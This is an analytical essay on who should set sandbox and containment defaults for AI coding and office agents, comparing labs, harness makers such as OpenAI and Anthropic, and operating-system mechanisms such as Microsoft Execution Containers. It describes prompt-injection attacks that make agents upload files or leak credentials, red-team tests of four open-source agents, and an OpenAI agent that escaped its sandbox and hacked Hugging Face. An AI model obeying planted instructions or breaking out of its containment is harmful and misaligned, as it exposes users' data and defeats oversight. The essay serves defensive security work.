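Another remedy is to treat text a user pastes differently from text they type. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, covers pasted text, among other topics. A harness may be able to detect pasting, but the lab can tell only if the harness marks the text. Even then, people often paste instructions they fully agree with, so the model would still have to guess which ones they had read carefully.

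Newer models are not clearly better in this respect. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. In Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, which left out the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model. These tests measured different things from the February exercise, so the newer models might do better or worse on the prompt used then.

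Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, either by keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or by blocking the connection to the outside address. Neither limit depends on who gave the instruction or why.

### What labs can't reach or know

When a lab releases an open-weight model, it publishes the trained model itself, and anyone can run it on their own hardware. Because the model no longer has to run on the lab's servers, the lab can't scan conversations, refuse access or correct faults in copies that people have already downloaded. Meta, for example, offers a separate set of safety tools with its open-weight Llama models, but whoever runs a model decides whether to install them. The model does keep its safety training, but users can weaken this by retraining the model.

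Labs can still set limits for their own customers. But someone who switches an OpenClaw agent from a hosted model to an open-weight one loses all the first lab's server-side safeguards, while the new model gets access to the same files and accounts. People may switch to save money or keep their data private, not to avoid safety measures. A sandbox on the computer would cover both models equally. If only labs set limits, and those limits were strict, the people most irritated by them would have a good reason to switch.

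Even with its own customers, a lab has little idea what each file or account is worth. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deleting a folder during a job. For someone who could rebuild the folder in an hour, the average loss is under four seconds of work per job. For a company that would have to spend $500,000 reconstructing its accounts, the average loss is $500 per job. The company should clearly pay for tighter limits or a backup, while the first user might reasonably do neither, but the lab may receive identical requests from both.

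Expertise in models also does not guarantee successful containment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI have reached other organisations' real systems during tests, although Anthropic's incidents involved a third party's test environment.

### Where the model's judgment matters most

Labs can answer much of this by pointing out that technical controls can't distinguish many harmful actions from proper ones. Suppose a company lets an agent answer customers' emails. A sandbox can restrict the agent to one mail account, and even to customers already on file. But it can't easily tell an honest answer from a misleading one, or detect that a friendly reply reveals another customer's private details, because its rules permit both the message and the recipient.

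In such cases, most of the company's protection comes from the model's behaviour. Cutting the attack success rate from 5% to 1% prevents four-fifths of the harm, if the attacks are otherwise the same. The model lab is best placed to do this because it can train the model and test it against millions of examples.

How many cases only the model can judge depends partly on how good the technical controls are. Claude Cowork's sandbox, for example, had to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic then added a check inside the sandbox that rejects any request to its servers that lacks that installation's own access token, so the sandbox could block the upload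 even if the model didn't recognize it as malicious.

The check works because software can determine exactly which token a request carries. There is no comparable check for whether an email will mislead the customer, so the company still has to rely on the model for that.

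## The argument for harness makers

Anthropic could add that token check only because it makes the harness as well as the model. According to Anthropic, only the software on the user's computer can tell where a request came from, so the check had to run there.

The case for letting harness makers set containment defaults generalises from examples like this:

1. The harness receives the user's request, works in the user's project folder and handles the actions that the model asks for.
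2. Its maker knows what kind of person the product is for, and can fit the limits to what that person is able to judge.
3. Its maker can release a new version within days if the limits turn out to be wrong.
4. So the harness maker should choose the default.

Harness makers know the work better than anyone else in the chain. But a company can be unable to enforce the limit it wants, as OpenAI found when it built a Windows sandbox for Codex. It can also choose a looser limit than it could enforce because it thinks that will win more users.

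### Three Windows tools that OpenAI turned down

The Codex sandbox works on a Mac as soon as the user installs it, because macOS includes a suitable tool called Seatbelt. Linux has bubblewrap. Wiesen, who worked on the Windows version, considered three candidates for an equivalent.

AppContainer is Windows' own sandbox for apps, and one of the security boundaries that Microsoft commits to fixing. It provides strong isolation, but it suits programs whose developers can list in advance everything the program will need. Codex's needs are much broader because it starts command shells, Python, build tools and whatever else the model calls. When OpenAI ships Codex, it can't know whether the tests for somebody's website will need a database.

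Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Windows. Any changes made inside it are deleted when the user closes it. It would have run almost any tool, but developers want an agent to work on their actual project with the tools they have already installed, and the sandbox starts with neither. It also isn't available on Windows Home.

The last candidate was integrity levels. Windows labels programs and files as low, medium or high, and stops a program from changing anything with a higher label than its own. OpenAI could have run the agent's commands at the low level and relabelled the project folder to match. But then every other low-level program on the computer could have changed the project too, including those labelled low because they are untrusted.

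This is good evidence for the claim about knowledge. Someone who ranked the candidates by strength alone would probably have picked AppContainer or Windows Sandbox, and developers would probably then have switched to Codex's unrestricted mode.

### Two designs for Codex on Windows

OpenAI then built its own sandbox and first tried to avoid asking for administrator rights. Windows normally decides whether a program may change a file by checking the permissions of the user who runs it. OpenAI used a write-restricted token, which adds a second check against a short list of other identities. Windows allows the change only if both checks succeed. OpenAI created an identity that belonged to no person, put it on the list and gave it write access to the project folder. The list also included "Everyone", a built-in identity that covers all users.

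| What a command tries to change | May the user change it? | May an identity on the list change it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of the website | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| A family photograph elsewhere on the disk | Yes | No | Refused |
| Codex's settings in the project folder | Yes | No, because OpenAI explicitly denies it | Refused |
| A file in a folder that anyone may write to | Yes | Yes, as "Everyone" | Allowed |

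OpenAI can't close the gap in the last row by itself, because it didn't set the permissions on those folders. Codex warns users when it finds such a folder, and OpenAI's help page *Windows* advises them to tighten the folder's permissions.

The first design had a much worse problem with the network, where its limits worked only if the program cooperated. It gave each command settings that directed web traffic to a dead address, and it put dummy versions of some connection tools where commands would find them before the real ones. If a program followed the settings, it failed to connect and Codex could then ask the user for permission, but a program that ignored them connected as usual. Wiesen calls these limits "advisory" and points out that plenty of harmless software would have ignored them too. They therefore don't meet the definition of containment used here.

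Windows Firewall can block a program whether it cooperates or not, but only an administrator can add the rules. It also couldn't match rules to the restricted token, so OpenAI couldn't write a rule specifically for the agent's commands. A rule against Codex wouldn't have applied to the programs that Codex starts. A rule against Python would have blocked the developer's own Python work, and a rule against the developer's account would have applied to everything they ran.

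OpenAI responded by creating two extra Windows accounts and blocking one of them at the firewall. Commands without network permission run under the blocked account, and commands with permission run under the other. Both kinds of command still run with the restricted token, so the file limits stay the same.

Using separate accounts made the system more complicated. Windows keeps users out of each other's folders, so the setup program has to give the new accounts permission to read the developer's files. Codex also couldn't reliably start a restricted command under another account, so OpenAI had to write a separate program to do it. The biggest drawback was that somebody with administrator rights now has to approve the setup.

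If nobody approves it, or a company's policy forbids new accounts or firewall changes, Codex can fall back to the first design and its weaker network limits. As a result, a developer who works without administrator rights, as Microsoft spent years encouraging people to do, may get the weaker sandbox until the IT department intervenes.

### What a harness maker needs from the operating system

A harness can refuse to start a command without anyone's help. Once the command is running, only the operating system can limit what it and the programs it starts do. OpenAI knew from the beginning that it wanted to block the network, and the months of work went into finding something in Windows that would do it. (Microsoft has since introduced its Execution Containers, which address this gap.)

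OpenAI still moved fairly fast. Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025. By the time InfoQ (2026) described the design in June 2026, OpenAI had built one version and replaced it with another. Microsoft's platform for security products took 26 months, though Microsoft had many more parties to satisfy.

Containment that depends on the operating system also depends on its version. When OpenAI moved its Linux sandbox to bubblewrap, it had to stop supporting WSL1, an older Microsoft system for running Linux programs on Windows. Windows 10 users get only "best effort" support.

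A harness maker's default also covers only its own harness. Suppose a developer has agents from three companies on one laptop, all able to open the same files, and only two of them block network access. If a library's documentation contains a malicious instruction, the developer is safe only as long as the third agent never reads it. The other two companies can't fix this, but an operating-system vendor could at least apply a minimum level of containment to all three agents.

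### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic contains each of its three main agent products differently. In the chat app, Claude can run code in a container, an isolated environment that Anthropic creates on its servers and deletes after the session. Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer, with the optional sandbox described earlier. Claude Cowork, for office work, runs commands in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

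| Product | Who it is mainly for | What a compromised agent could damage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Anyone | Files in that session | Claude can't work on files on the user's computer |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Programmers | The project folder | The user must judge requests to go further |
| Claude Cowork | Office workers | Folders the user has shared, and any connected services | A virtual machine is slow to start and hard to monitor |

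Anthropic's rule is that isolation should match the user's ability to supervise. Claude Code can therefore ask programmers to judge a command, while Cowork needs a boundary that never depends on an office worker's judgment of one. Cowork users can still choose which folders to share, and can allow changes to a folder but no deletions. This would suit someone who wants help with a folder of invoices and must not lose any.

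The rule also explains why Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork when OpenAI had turned one down for Codex. A programmer's project depends on dozens of tools already on the computer, but an office worker's spreadsheet doesn't, so very little is lost by opening it in a separate system. Both decisions look right, and an operating-system vendor that set one default for all agents would have got one of them wrong.

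A harness maker knows its typical user but has to guess about the rest, which weakens the argument for letting it set the defaults. If a coding agent had a million users and 5% of them couldn't read commands, 50,000 people would have a default designed for someone else. The 5% is made up, but people who have never programmed do use coding agents to build websites. Experts can be inattentive too. The person who ran the malicious prompt in the February exercise worked at Anthropic.

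### What failed in Anthropic's products

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code. In three of them, Claude Code processed a project's own settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a developer who only wanted to look at a stranger's project could have run the stranger's code. The permission prompt itself worked, and Anthropic fixed all three vulnerabilities by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the settings.

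The upload through Anthropic's own servers, which led to the token check, was a different kind of mistake. Anthropic now says approving a destination means approving everything a person can do there. The same reasoning applies to any service where strangers can open accounts, such as a file-sharing site.

The virtual machine caused trouble even when nothing broke into or out of it. Companies run security software that checks running programs for signs of an attack, but it can't check those inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company may reasonably prefer a weaker sandbox that it can monitor.

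Anthropic's general lesson from these cases is that standard components, such as virtual machines and established sandboxing tools, held, while components it wrote itself, such as the program that checked network destinations, failed. Later reports fit this pattern at least in part. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (July 2026) covers weaknesses in Anthropic's own software around the Windows virtual machine. Anthropic doesn't consider them a security issue, because an attacker would already have to be running programs on the computer. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers a similar problem on Macs, which Anthropic has partly fixed.

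The lesson is sound but hard to follow completely. Standard components have been through years of attacks and repairs, but their task is also easier. A virtual machine has to keep two systems apart, and that doesn't depend on what Cowork is for. Somebody still has to decide which folders and services the agent needs, and no standard component includes that decision. For Codex on Windows, OpenAI used ordinary Windows accounts, tokens and firewall rules, but had to write all the code that joins them together. Harness makers can keep this custom part small but can't avoid it, and it is also the part they are supposed to be better at than everyone else.

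### Four open-source agents compared

Many harness makers lack the large security teams that OpenAI and Anthropic have, and OpenClaw is the most prominent example. OpenClaw and its imitators run on a computer that the user controls and connect to the user's email, calendar and messaging accounts. They can also gain abilities by installing "skills", which are instructions, sometimes bundled with programs, that other people have written.

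Pirch and colleagues sorted these agents into four types and tested the most popular of each in May 2026. OpenClaw represented agents designed to have as many features as possible, IronClaw those designed primarily for security, and Nanobot those designed to have little code. The fourth, Nvidia's NemoClaw, runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox.

The researchers tried 16 attacks on each agent, such as reading another user's secrets, changing the agent's configuration and deleting its logs. They restored a clean copy of the system before each attack and monitored the operating system to see what happened, rather than rely on the agent's account. They used the recommended default settings wherever they could. The main exception was that they switched on Nanobot's sandbox, which works only on Linux and is normally off.

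| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, out of 16 | Attacks that didn't apply | Successes among the five sandbox attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Nanobot, sandbox on | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The comparison between OpenClaw and NemoClaw is the most useful because both use the same underlying agent. Two companies rarely choose different defaults for the same agent. Nvidia, the outsider, chose stricter defaults for NemoClaw, and they stopped five attacks that OpenClaw's defaults allowed.

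The sandboxes stopped most of the attacks they were meant to stop. Across the three agents that had one, only two of the 15 sandbox attacks succeeded, compared with 23 of the 28 other attacks that applied to those agents. All four agents gave one user's private data to another and sent messages to people who had never contacted them. A sandbox around the whole agent does little to prevent this, because the agent needs both the data and the messaging account to do its work. The harness maker would have to separate one user's data from another's inside the agent, and none of the four did.

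These counts are not estimates of risk, because Pirch and colleagues chose the attacks to test particular defences and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. An attack that works half the time would be counted as successful in about seven cases out of eight.

Pirch and colleagues also ran the main test with one open-weight model, Qwen3.5, and the choice of model mattered more for some agents than for others. When they repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with other models, successes fell from 16 to 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. For IronClaw, they fell from seven to six at the lowest. The paper's conclusion that the model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks is fair for IronClaw, but the OpenClaw results suggest that a good model can make up for a lot of missing containment. However, the researchers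 didn't adapt the failed OpenClaw attacks to each model, so a patient attacker would probably succeed with more than five against GPT-5.5.

OpenClaw had also collected more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities within about five months of its release, including five critical ones and 41 of high severity. This count is a poor way to judge the sandbox default, because a vulnerability is code that doesn't do what its maker intended, while OpenClaw's commands run outside a sandbox by design. In September 2026, an outside audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none of them critical, and its makers fixed all those they could act on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), but the sandbox was still off by default.

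Closed products aren't necessarily safer than open-source ones. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two authorised attempts by IBM researchers to break into commercial agents in 2025. The researchers found weaknesses much like those in open-source agents. One maker had relied on user approval and lists of permitted commands, and argued that anyone who invoked the agent was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Two products are too few to judge an industry, but this maker chose its defaults badly even though it had access to the task, the workspace and every requested action.

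### Whether competition weakens defaults

OpenClaw's makers leave the sandbox off because the product, in its default setup, is what OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* calls "a personal assistant for one trusted operator". Its commands run on the owner's computer without prompts, and organisations that want stricter limits have to configure them. This reasoning is incomplete because the agent also reads emails and web pages from strangers.

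People also use software in ways its makers didn't plan for. The United Nations University reports that 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were exposed to the internet in early 2026, and argues that software designed for one user becomes a security failure when an organisation uses it. Under Anthropic's rule, OpenClaw should have one of the tightest defaults of any agent. A researcher told Fortune (2026) that most average users are unlikely to fully understand its security problems, and that more access makes such agents more fun and more dangerous.

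Competition could push harness makers to ship agents without strict sandboxes. Suppose a strict sandbox takes 20 minutes of each new user's time, worth $10, and cuts the yearly chance of a $20,000 loss from 0.2% to 0.1%. The sandbox is worth having, because it saves the average user $20 a year. But someone who spends a week trying two agents, one with the sandbox and one without, will notice the 20 minutes and almost certainly won't notice the difference in risk of one incident in about 52,000 weeks of use. Even honest reviews and recommendations will therefore favour the agent without the sandbox.

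The popularity figures are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence. In May 2026, OpenClaw had about 366,000 GitHub stars, which programmers use as bookmarks, compared with 12,000 for IronClaw. OpenClaw came first and has more features, so its lax default may have had little to do with its popularity. Nanobot is a closer match for IronClaw, because the two projects began a day apart. Nanobot, whose sandbox is off by default, had more than three times as many stars as IronClaw. But the two differ in many other ways, and a star doesn't show that anybody uses the product.

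OpenClaw says that version 2.0, released in August 2026, cut or simplified much of the configuration and moved the rest out of the initial setup so that people could start their first conversation sooner. TechSpot notes that the sandbox stayed off by default. When people see fewer settings on the first day, more people will keep the maker's defaults. OpenClaw is free, and a non-profit foundation has run it since July, so makers evidently face pressure to be convenient even without a profit motive.

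Yet the same release tightened other defaults. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the installer now stops before it exposes an agent to the network without authentication. Few owners want strangers to control their agent, so they lose almost nothing from the change. Competition also hasn't stopped Anthropic from selling Claude Cowork, an agent that runs in a virtual machine. TechSpot names it among the products that have taken OpenClaw's ideas and many of its potential users.

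Competition seems to weaken a default mainly when users notice the inconvenience immediately but don't see the benefit. Codex's sandbox survives as a default partly because users quickly notice that they get fewer approval prompts. Harness makers are least likely to turn on limits that users experience only as an obstacle, such as a block on messaging new contacts, unless their competitors do the same.

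### Whether customers know what they have

Frequent releases make it possible to fix a bad default quickly, but they also make it harder for customers to keep track of changes. Before version 2.0, OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. If a company took two weeks to check one release, about six more would have come out by the time it finished. Most of them probably didn't change the security settings, but the company would have had to check them to find out.

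Some changes alter the containment itself. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop out of the virtual machine, so that only the agent's commands ran inside. It also moved out the locally installed tools that users connect, partly because some had to reach other programs on the computer. Anthropic says moving the loop had minimal security impact, since the virtual machine still limits the code the agent runs. That seems right for the agent's own commands. But a connected tool now runs like any other software on the computer, and a customer who had approved the original design would need to assess those tools again.

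Documentation can become outdated too. An older page of OpenAI's documentation describes the Windows sandbox as experimental, with restrictions derived from AppContainer, which Wiesen says OpenAI rejected. The page may have been accurate for an early version, but a customer who found both descriptions would still have trouble working out which one applied to their computer.

Two people with the same version of Codex can have different protection, depending on whether an administrator approved the setup. *Codex tip*, a post on OpenAI's forum, explains how Windows users can set up the stronger sandbox by hand. Harness makers also disagree about what should happen when a sandbox can't start. Claude Code shows a warning and continues without one, and Codex on Windows can switch to its weaker sandbox. OpenClaw refuses to run the command if the owner has configured it to use the sandbox.

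Customers need a reliable way to see which limits are in force on a particular machine. OpenClaw's defaults are lax, but it has a command that displays the limits and another that warns when the settings have drifted. Both would be worth copying, but they rely on the harness to inspect itself. When Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw's security-audit component, it missed dangerous code written in a slightly different form from the one it checked for.

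## The argument for operating-system vendors

A harness that inspects its own limits can be wrong about them, as OpenClaw's security-audit component was. The operating system underneath enforces its rules whatever the harness reports, and that gives its vendor a claim to set the defaults:

1. The operating system handles every attempt to open a local file, start a program or make a network connection.
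2. An agent can't rewrite rules that the operating system enforces.
3. One mechanism can serve every harness on the computer.
4. So the operating-system vendor should set the containment default.

The premises are mostly true, but they are about enforcing limits and don't show who should choose them. In 2026, Microsoft built a system on these premises that leaves most decisions about limits to others.

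### How Microsoft Execution Containers work

Microsoft previewed Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June 2026 and made it generally available on Windows 11 on 7 October. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the post about the release, states the principle behind it: "An agent cannot be its own security authority." An agent may follow hidden instructions or pick a bad method, so it shouldn't decide how much access it gets. According to the post, the developer or the organisation should define the boundary, and something independent of the agent should enforce it.

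MXC's source code is public, and *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) traces what the June version did. The harness gives MXC a command and a policy, which lists the files the command may read or change, its network access, and what it may do with the screen and clipboard. MXC picks a type of container and translates the policy into that container's own rules. On Windows, it creates the new process suspended and attaches the limits before letting it run. The process also starts with a clean set of environment variables, the settings that a program normally inherits from whatever started it. Developers often keep passwords and keys in these variables.

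The standard container on Windows is AppContainer, which OpenAI rejected for Codex because a harness maker can't list in advance everything an agent will need. MXC also requires such a list, but a harness can write a new one for each command. Microsoft's toolkit helps by finding the programming tools installed on the computer and giving the command read access to them. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes updated after the October release, also describes an audit mode, which runs a trusted tool, records what it accesses and writes a policy from the record. The sandbox is off during that run, so audit mode is unsafe for untrusted code.

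MXC also addresses the firewall problem that led OpenAI to create extra Windows accounts. Holmwood found code that ties each firewall rule to the container's identity, so a rule can block the agent's Python commands without blocking the developer's. Microsoft's June documentation still listed filtering by host as unsupported on Windows. By October, a developer could at least write a policy that denied all outgoing connections, and CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) includes an example.

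A second kind of containment, session isolation, runs the agent under its own Windows account. Microsoft recommends it for long-running work and for agents that need their own desktop, although it planned to support only sessions without a desktop in the first release. The agent's account can't open the user's personal folders until the harness shares them, and Windows records the agent's actions under the agent's name.

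In the June version, sharing a folder also shared everything below it, so a harness that shared the top of a drive would have given the agent nearly the whole disk. MXC silently dropped such requests for all 26 possible drive letters and for several system folders. A comment in the code calls this an emergency mitigation and lists ways around it, such as links that point to a forbidden folder.

### What Microsoft has finished

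General availability doesn't cover everything that Microsoft has announced for MXC.

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Process containers on Windows | Generally available since October; they need Windows 11 24H2 or later |
| Session isolation | Experimental in June; among the containers available in October, according to CodeReport Global |
| Linux containers on Windows | Planned in June; among the containers available in October |
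| Micro-VMs (small, fast virtual machines) | Experimental in October |
| Control through Intune, and agent identities in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service | Promised "soon" in October |
| MXC on Microsoft's rented cloud PCs | Planned in June |

The Linux containers rely on a separate Windows feature that Microsoft released at the end of September (OSnews, *WSL containers are now generally available*, 2026).

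In June, Microsoft warned against treating any Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC) profile as a security boundary and said that its toolkit sometimes generated overly permissive policies. It removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the general release. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* points out that no container changed when Microsoft removed the warning, and still recommends treating MXC as a guardrail.

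That seems the right reading for now, because deleting a warning doesn't commit Microsoft to repairing flaws. Microsoft has already made that commitment for AppContainer, so if a program breaks out of one, a security update should follow. Microsoft's obligation to customers is much less clear if MXC translates a policy too loosely and AppContainer then correctly enforces the wrong rule. Microsoft called Administrator Protection a security boundary in 2025 and reclassified it in 2026, which is a reason to wait for a written commitment.

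### Whether an agent can change the rules

An agent that isn't allowed to edit the operating system's rules can still get past them if it finds a flaw in the code that enforces them. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent system that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its June post, Microsoft acknowledges research showing that language models are getting better at such escapes.

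Programs in an ordinary sandbox share the computer's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let them out. Microsoft plans to address this with micro-VMs. A micro-VM has its own small kernel, and an agent that takes control of that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine. The usual objection is that virtual machines are slow, which was one of the drawbacks of the one in Claude Cowork. According to the documentation described in *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, one of Microsoft's micro-VMs should start in about a tenth of a second and use about 100 MB of memory. The fast start works only on Windows.

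The harness is a more ordinary weakness. Microsoft lets developers choose how much of an agent to contain, from a single command to the whole agent. If a developer contains only the commands, the harness stays outside the container with the user's full authority, and it also writes the policies. An attacker who subverts the harness can make it request a container with looser rules, without having to break MXC. Such an attack is plausible because all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined left attackers a path to the code that checked file access.

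Developers can close this gap by putting the whole harness in a container. Administrators could also close it by setting a limit that no harness can exceed, if the Intune controls allow that. In both cases the rules have to come from outside the harness, so the second premise requires both that the operating system enforce the rules and that something other than the harness set them.

### The website job in a container

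Suppose the harness runs every command of the website job in a container that lets it edit the site's code, read but not change the server configuration, and connect only to a code library and the hosting company.

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit a page and run the tests | Allowed |
| Read the server configuration | Allowed |
| Rewrite the configuration file | Refused |
| Run a deployment script that rewrites the file | Refused, because the limits also cover programs the command starts |
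| Send the configuration to a stranger's server | Refused, because the address isn't on the list |
| Change the live server through the hosting company's website, with the developer's password | Allowed, if the agent has the password |
| Put the wrong price on a page | Allowed |

The three refusals are a gain because Windows blocks the write regardless of why the model attempts it. A user might have approved the script at a permission prompt, since its name looks routine, and even a well-trained model might have run it.

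The result also depends on where the configuration file is, and in many projects it is inside the folder the agent has to edit. The June version of MXC couldn't deny access to particular paths on Windows, but by October it could. Denying access to the file would presumably also stop the agent from reading it, so the developer might have to choose between protecting the configuration and letting the agent see how the site works. Moving the file out of the project would solve this, but only somebody who knows the project would think of it.

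### Agents that never ask for a container

MXC contains a program only if the program, or whoever starts it, requests a container. Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* describes it as a toolkit, "not a product you buy". If an agent's maker doesn't use MXC or supply its own sandbox, the agent still runs in the user's session with the user's permissions.

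Windows therefore has two very different defaults for agents. Microsoft chose a strict default for process containers, where a command can reach almost nothing until a policy permits it. But programs have to opt in to containment, and commands run outside a container can still reach everything the user can.

This resembles Data Execution Prevention on home computers, which covered only programs set to use it. Many popular programs still lacked it years later. MXC has made a better start. Millward named seven products that supported it in October and at least nine more that were expected to, including Claude Code, Perplexity and Manus. But a harness that supports MXC can leave it switched off, so its agents may not be contained.

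Employers may eventually be able to do more. Microsoft's June post says that companies can use Intune to require MXC isolation. Millward describes the coming controls more narrowly, as governing how Windows evaluates container requests from agents that already use MXC. Such controls would not affect an agent that never requests a container. A company could still ban that agent from its computers by other means, but a home user has no IT department to do so.

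A skilled user can also contain an agent that wasn't built to use MXC, because MXC includes a small program that starts any command in a container. But the user would have to write the policy and work out why things broke. Most of the non-users in Prasakis's survey had never considered a sandbox, so very few people are likely to go to this trouble.

Microsoft could go further and put every agent in a container unless the user objected, which would be the universal default that the argument calls for. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) gives some evidence of how the company might design such a default. It describes an experimental version of Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs. The feature was off until the user turned it on. The agent then ran under its own account on its own desktop, which Microsoft said it built on security boundaries that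 it would defend. Here the operating-system vendor also chose which files the agent could access at the start, including those in some of the user's standard folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures.

That default could easily be wrong for the website job. The agent couldn't open the site if the developer kept it in `C:\projects`, but it could open tax returns stored in Documents. This was a preview, and Microsoft promised finer controls before a wider release. Still, any operating-system vendor would find this mistake hard to avoid, because it can locate standard folders like Documents on every computer but can't know which folder a particular job needs.

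### macOS and Linux

Harness makers already rely on operating-system mechanisms on the other two systems. Prasakis counts the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Grok Build among those that share the computer's kernel. Operating-system vendors differ in how far they support this use.

On a Mac, agent harnesses usually restrict commands with Seatbelt. The harness writes a profile of what a command may do, and the kernel enforces it. In its manual, Apple has for years marked `sandbox-exec`, the command that applies these profiles, as deprecated, which means that Apple discourages its use and may one day remove it. Apple directs developers to the App Sandbox instead. But the App Sandbox requires developers to declare a program's needs before release, so it is a poor substitute for a profile that a harness writes just before each command.

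Apple probably won't remove Seatbelt suddenly, since many large Mac programs use custom sandbox rules and would break without it. Still, containing coding agents on Macs depends on a tool that Apple tells people not to use. Official support for Seatbelt would help harness makers more than a default from Apple.

Linux offers at least two containment mechanisms. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the disk, containing only the files the harness puts there. Landlock, which has been part of the Linux kernel since 2021, lets a program give up access to files. Neither the program nor anything it starts afterwards can regain that access. Landlock needs no administrator rights and doesn't use the kernel feature that Ubuntu restricted, so it avoids the trouble bubblewrap had on Ubuntu. It can't limit connections by website name, so a harness needs something else for that.

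| System | Mechanism that harnesses commonly use | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | MXC, or the harness maker's own sandbox | Microsoft promotes MXC for agents |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Apple has deprecated the command that applies it |
| Linux | Bubblewrap or Landlock | Varies between distributions |

Linux also has no single vendor to set a default. Different groups write the kernel, bubblewrap and each distribution, and their decisions can conflict, as when Ubuntu's restriction stopped the sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex from working. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* reports that Red Hat has connected its AI platform to OpenShell, Nvidia's sandbox for agents, and enforces limits with SELinux. But this is a product for companies and doesn't set a default for everyone who installs Linux. The article also describes Guardian Shell, which uses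 Landlock and other kernel features to limit agents without changing their code. It shows that a system can contain an agent without the cooperation of the agent's maker, provided that somebody launches the agent through it. The article concludes that no single model dominates yet.

### One mechanism for every harness

MXC also runs on macOS, where it uses Seatbelt, and on Linux, where it uses bubblewrap. A harness maker can write one policy and let MXC translate it for each system, which would have saved OpenAI a good deal of work. The argument's third premise is strongest here.

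But a common layer can offer only what each system underneath can enforce. On a Mac, MXC rejects any rule that permits or blocks particular websites or addresses, because Seatbelt has no such feature. Willison pointed out in an online discussion of MXC that Anthropic's own sandbox software uses the same Mac mechanism and supports lists of permitted websites. MXC's documentation suggests using a proxy, a program that checks the destination of all the agent's traffic, which must pass through it. So a harness maker that wants this protection on a Mac has to add its own component, the kind of custom code that failed in Anthropic's products.

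A flaw in a shared mechanism also affects every harness that uses it. An attacker would need a separate way out of each of seven different sandboxes, but may need only one if all seven harnesses use MXC. Some programmers in the same discussion doubted the quality of MXC's code. One counted about 350,000 lines, though another replied that at least half were comments or tests. Somebody also claimed to have escaped the sandbox, but gave no evidence when asked. None of this shows that MXC is unsafe. It is also likely to get far more scrutiny than seven private sandboxes would, and Microsoft can repair it once for everybody. Sharing is probably better on balance, as long as repairs arrive quickly.

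### Permitted actions that don't help the user

The last row of the website table shows the most basic objection to relying on the operating system. Windows can stop the agent from writing to the wrong file, but it can't check whether a permitted write is good. An agent uses the same permission to put the wrong price on a page as to put the right one.

Defenders of operating-system limits can reply that the limits are useful even if they don't cover every decision. A policy that blocks an agent from most of the disk and most of the internet leaves far fewer actions for the user or the model to get right. The operating system can also help after a mistake. According to Microsoft, Windows can tag the processes that an agent starts, so it could in principle save the earlier version of every file those processes change and let the user restore them all. This would correct a wrong price but wouldn't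 reverse an order that a customer had already placed.

A more ambitious reply is that the system can forbid dangerous combinations of permissions without information about why each one is needed. Suppose the server configuration file contains a database password. The harness could give one command permission to read the file and a different command network access, so that neither could steal the password alone.

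But the two commands are connected through the model. The harness sends the output of the first command back to the model, which can then write the password into the text of the second. Windows would detect only a permitted program connecting to a permitted address. Containing the whole harness wouldn't fully solve this either, because the harness must send the conversation to the model's servers. The reliable remedy is to keep the password out of any file the agent can read, which requires somebody to know that it is in one.

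### Agents that act online

An agent can do a lot of damage without touching a local file, for example by using the developer's password to change the live server. CodeReport Global gives the examples of GitHub and Jira, a service for tracking work. A local sandbox can block the connection to either service, but it can't control what an account may do once it is connected. Some agents don't run on the user's computer.

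One reply is to give the agent its own online identity. The hosting company could then let the developer's account change the configuration and the agent's account only read it. The server would refuse any change attempted through the agent's account, wherever the request came from. Microsoft plans to use Entra for this. A separate identity will help only where the online service accepts it and offers narrow enough permissions, and a small hosting company with one password per customer does neither.

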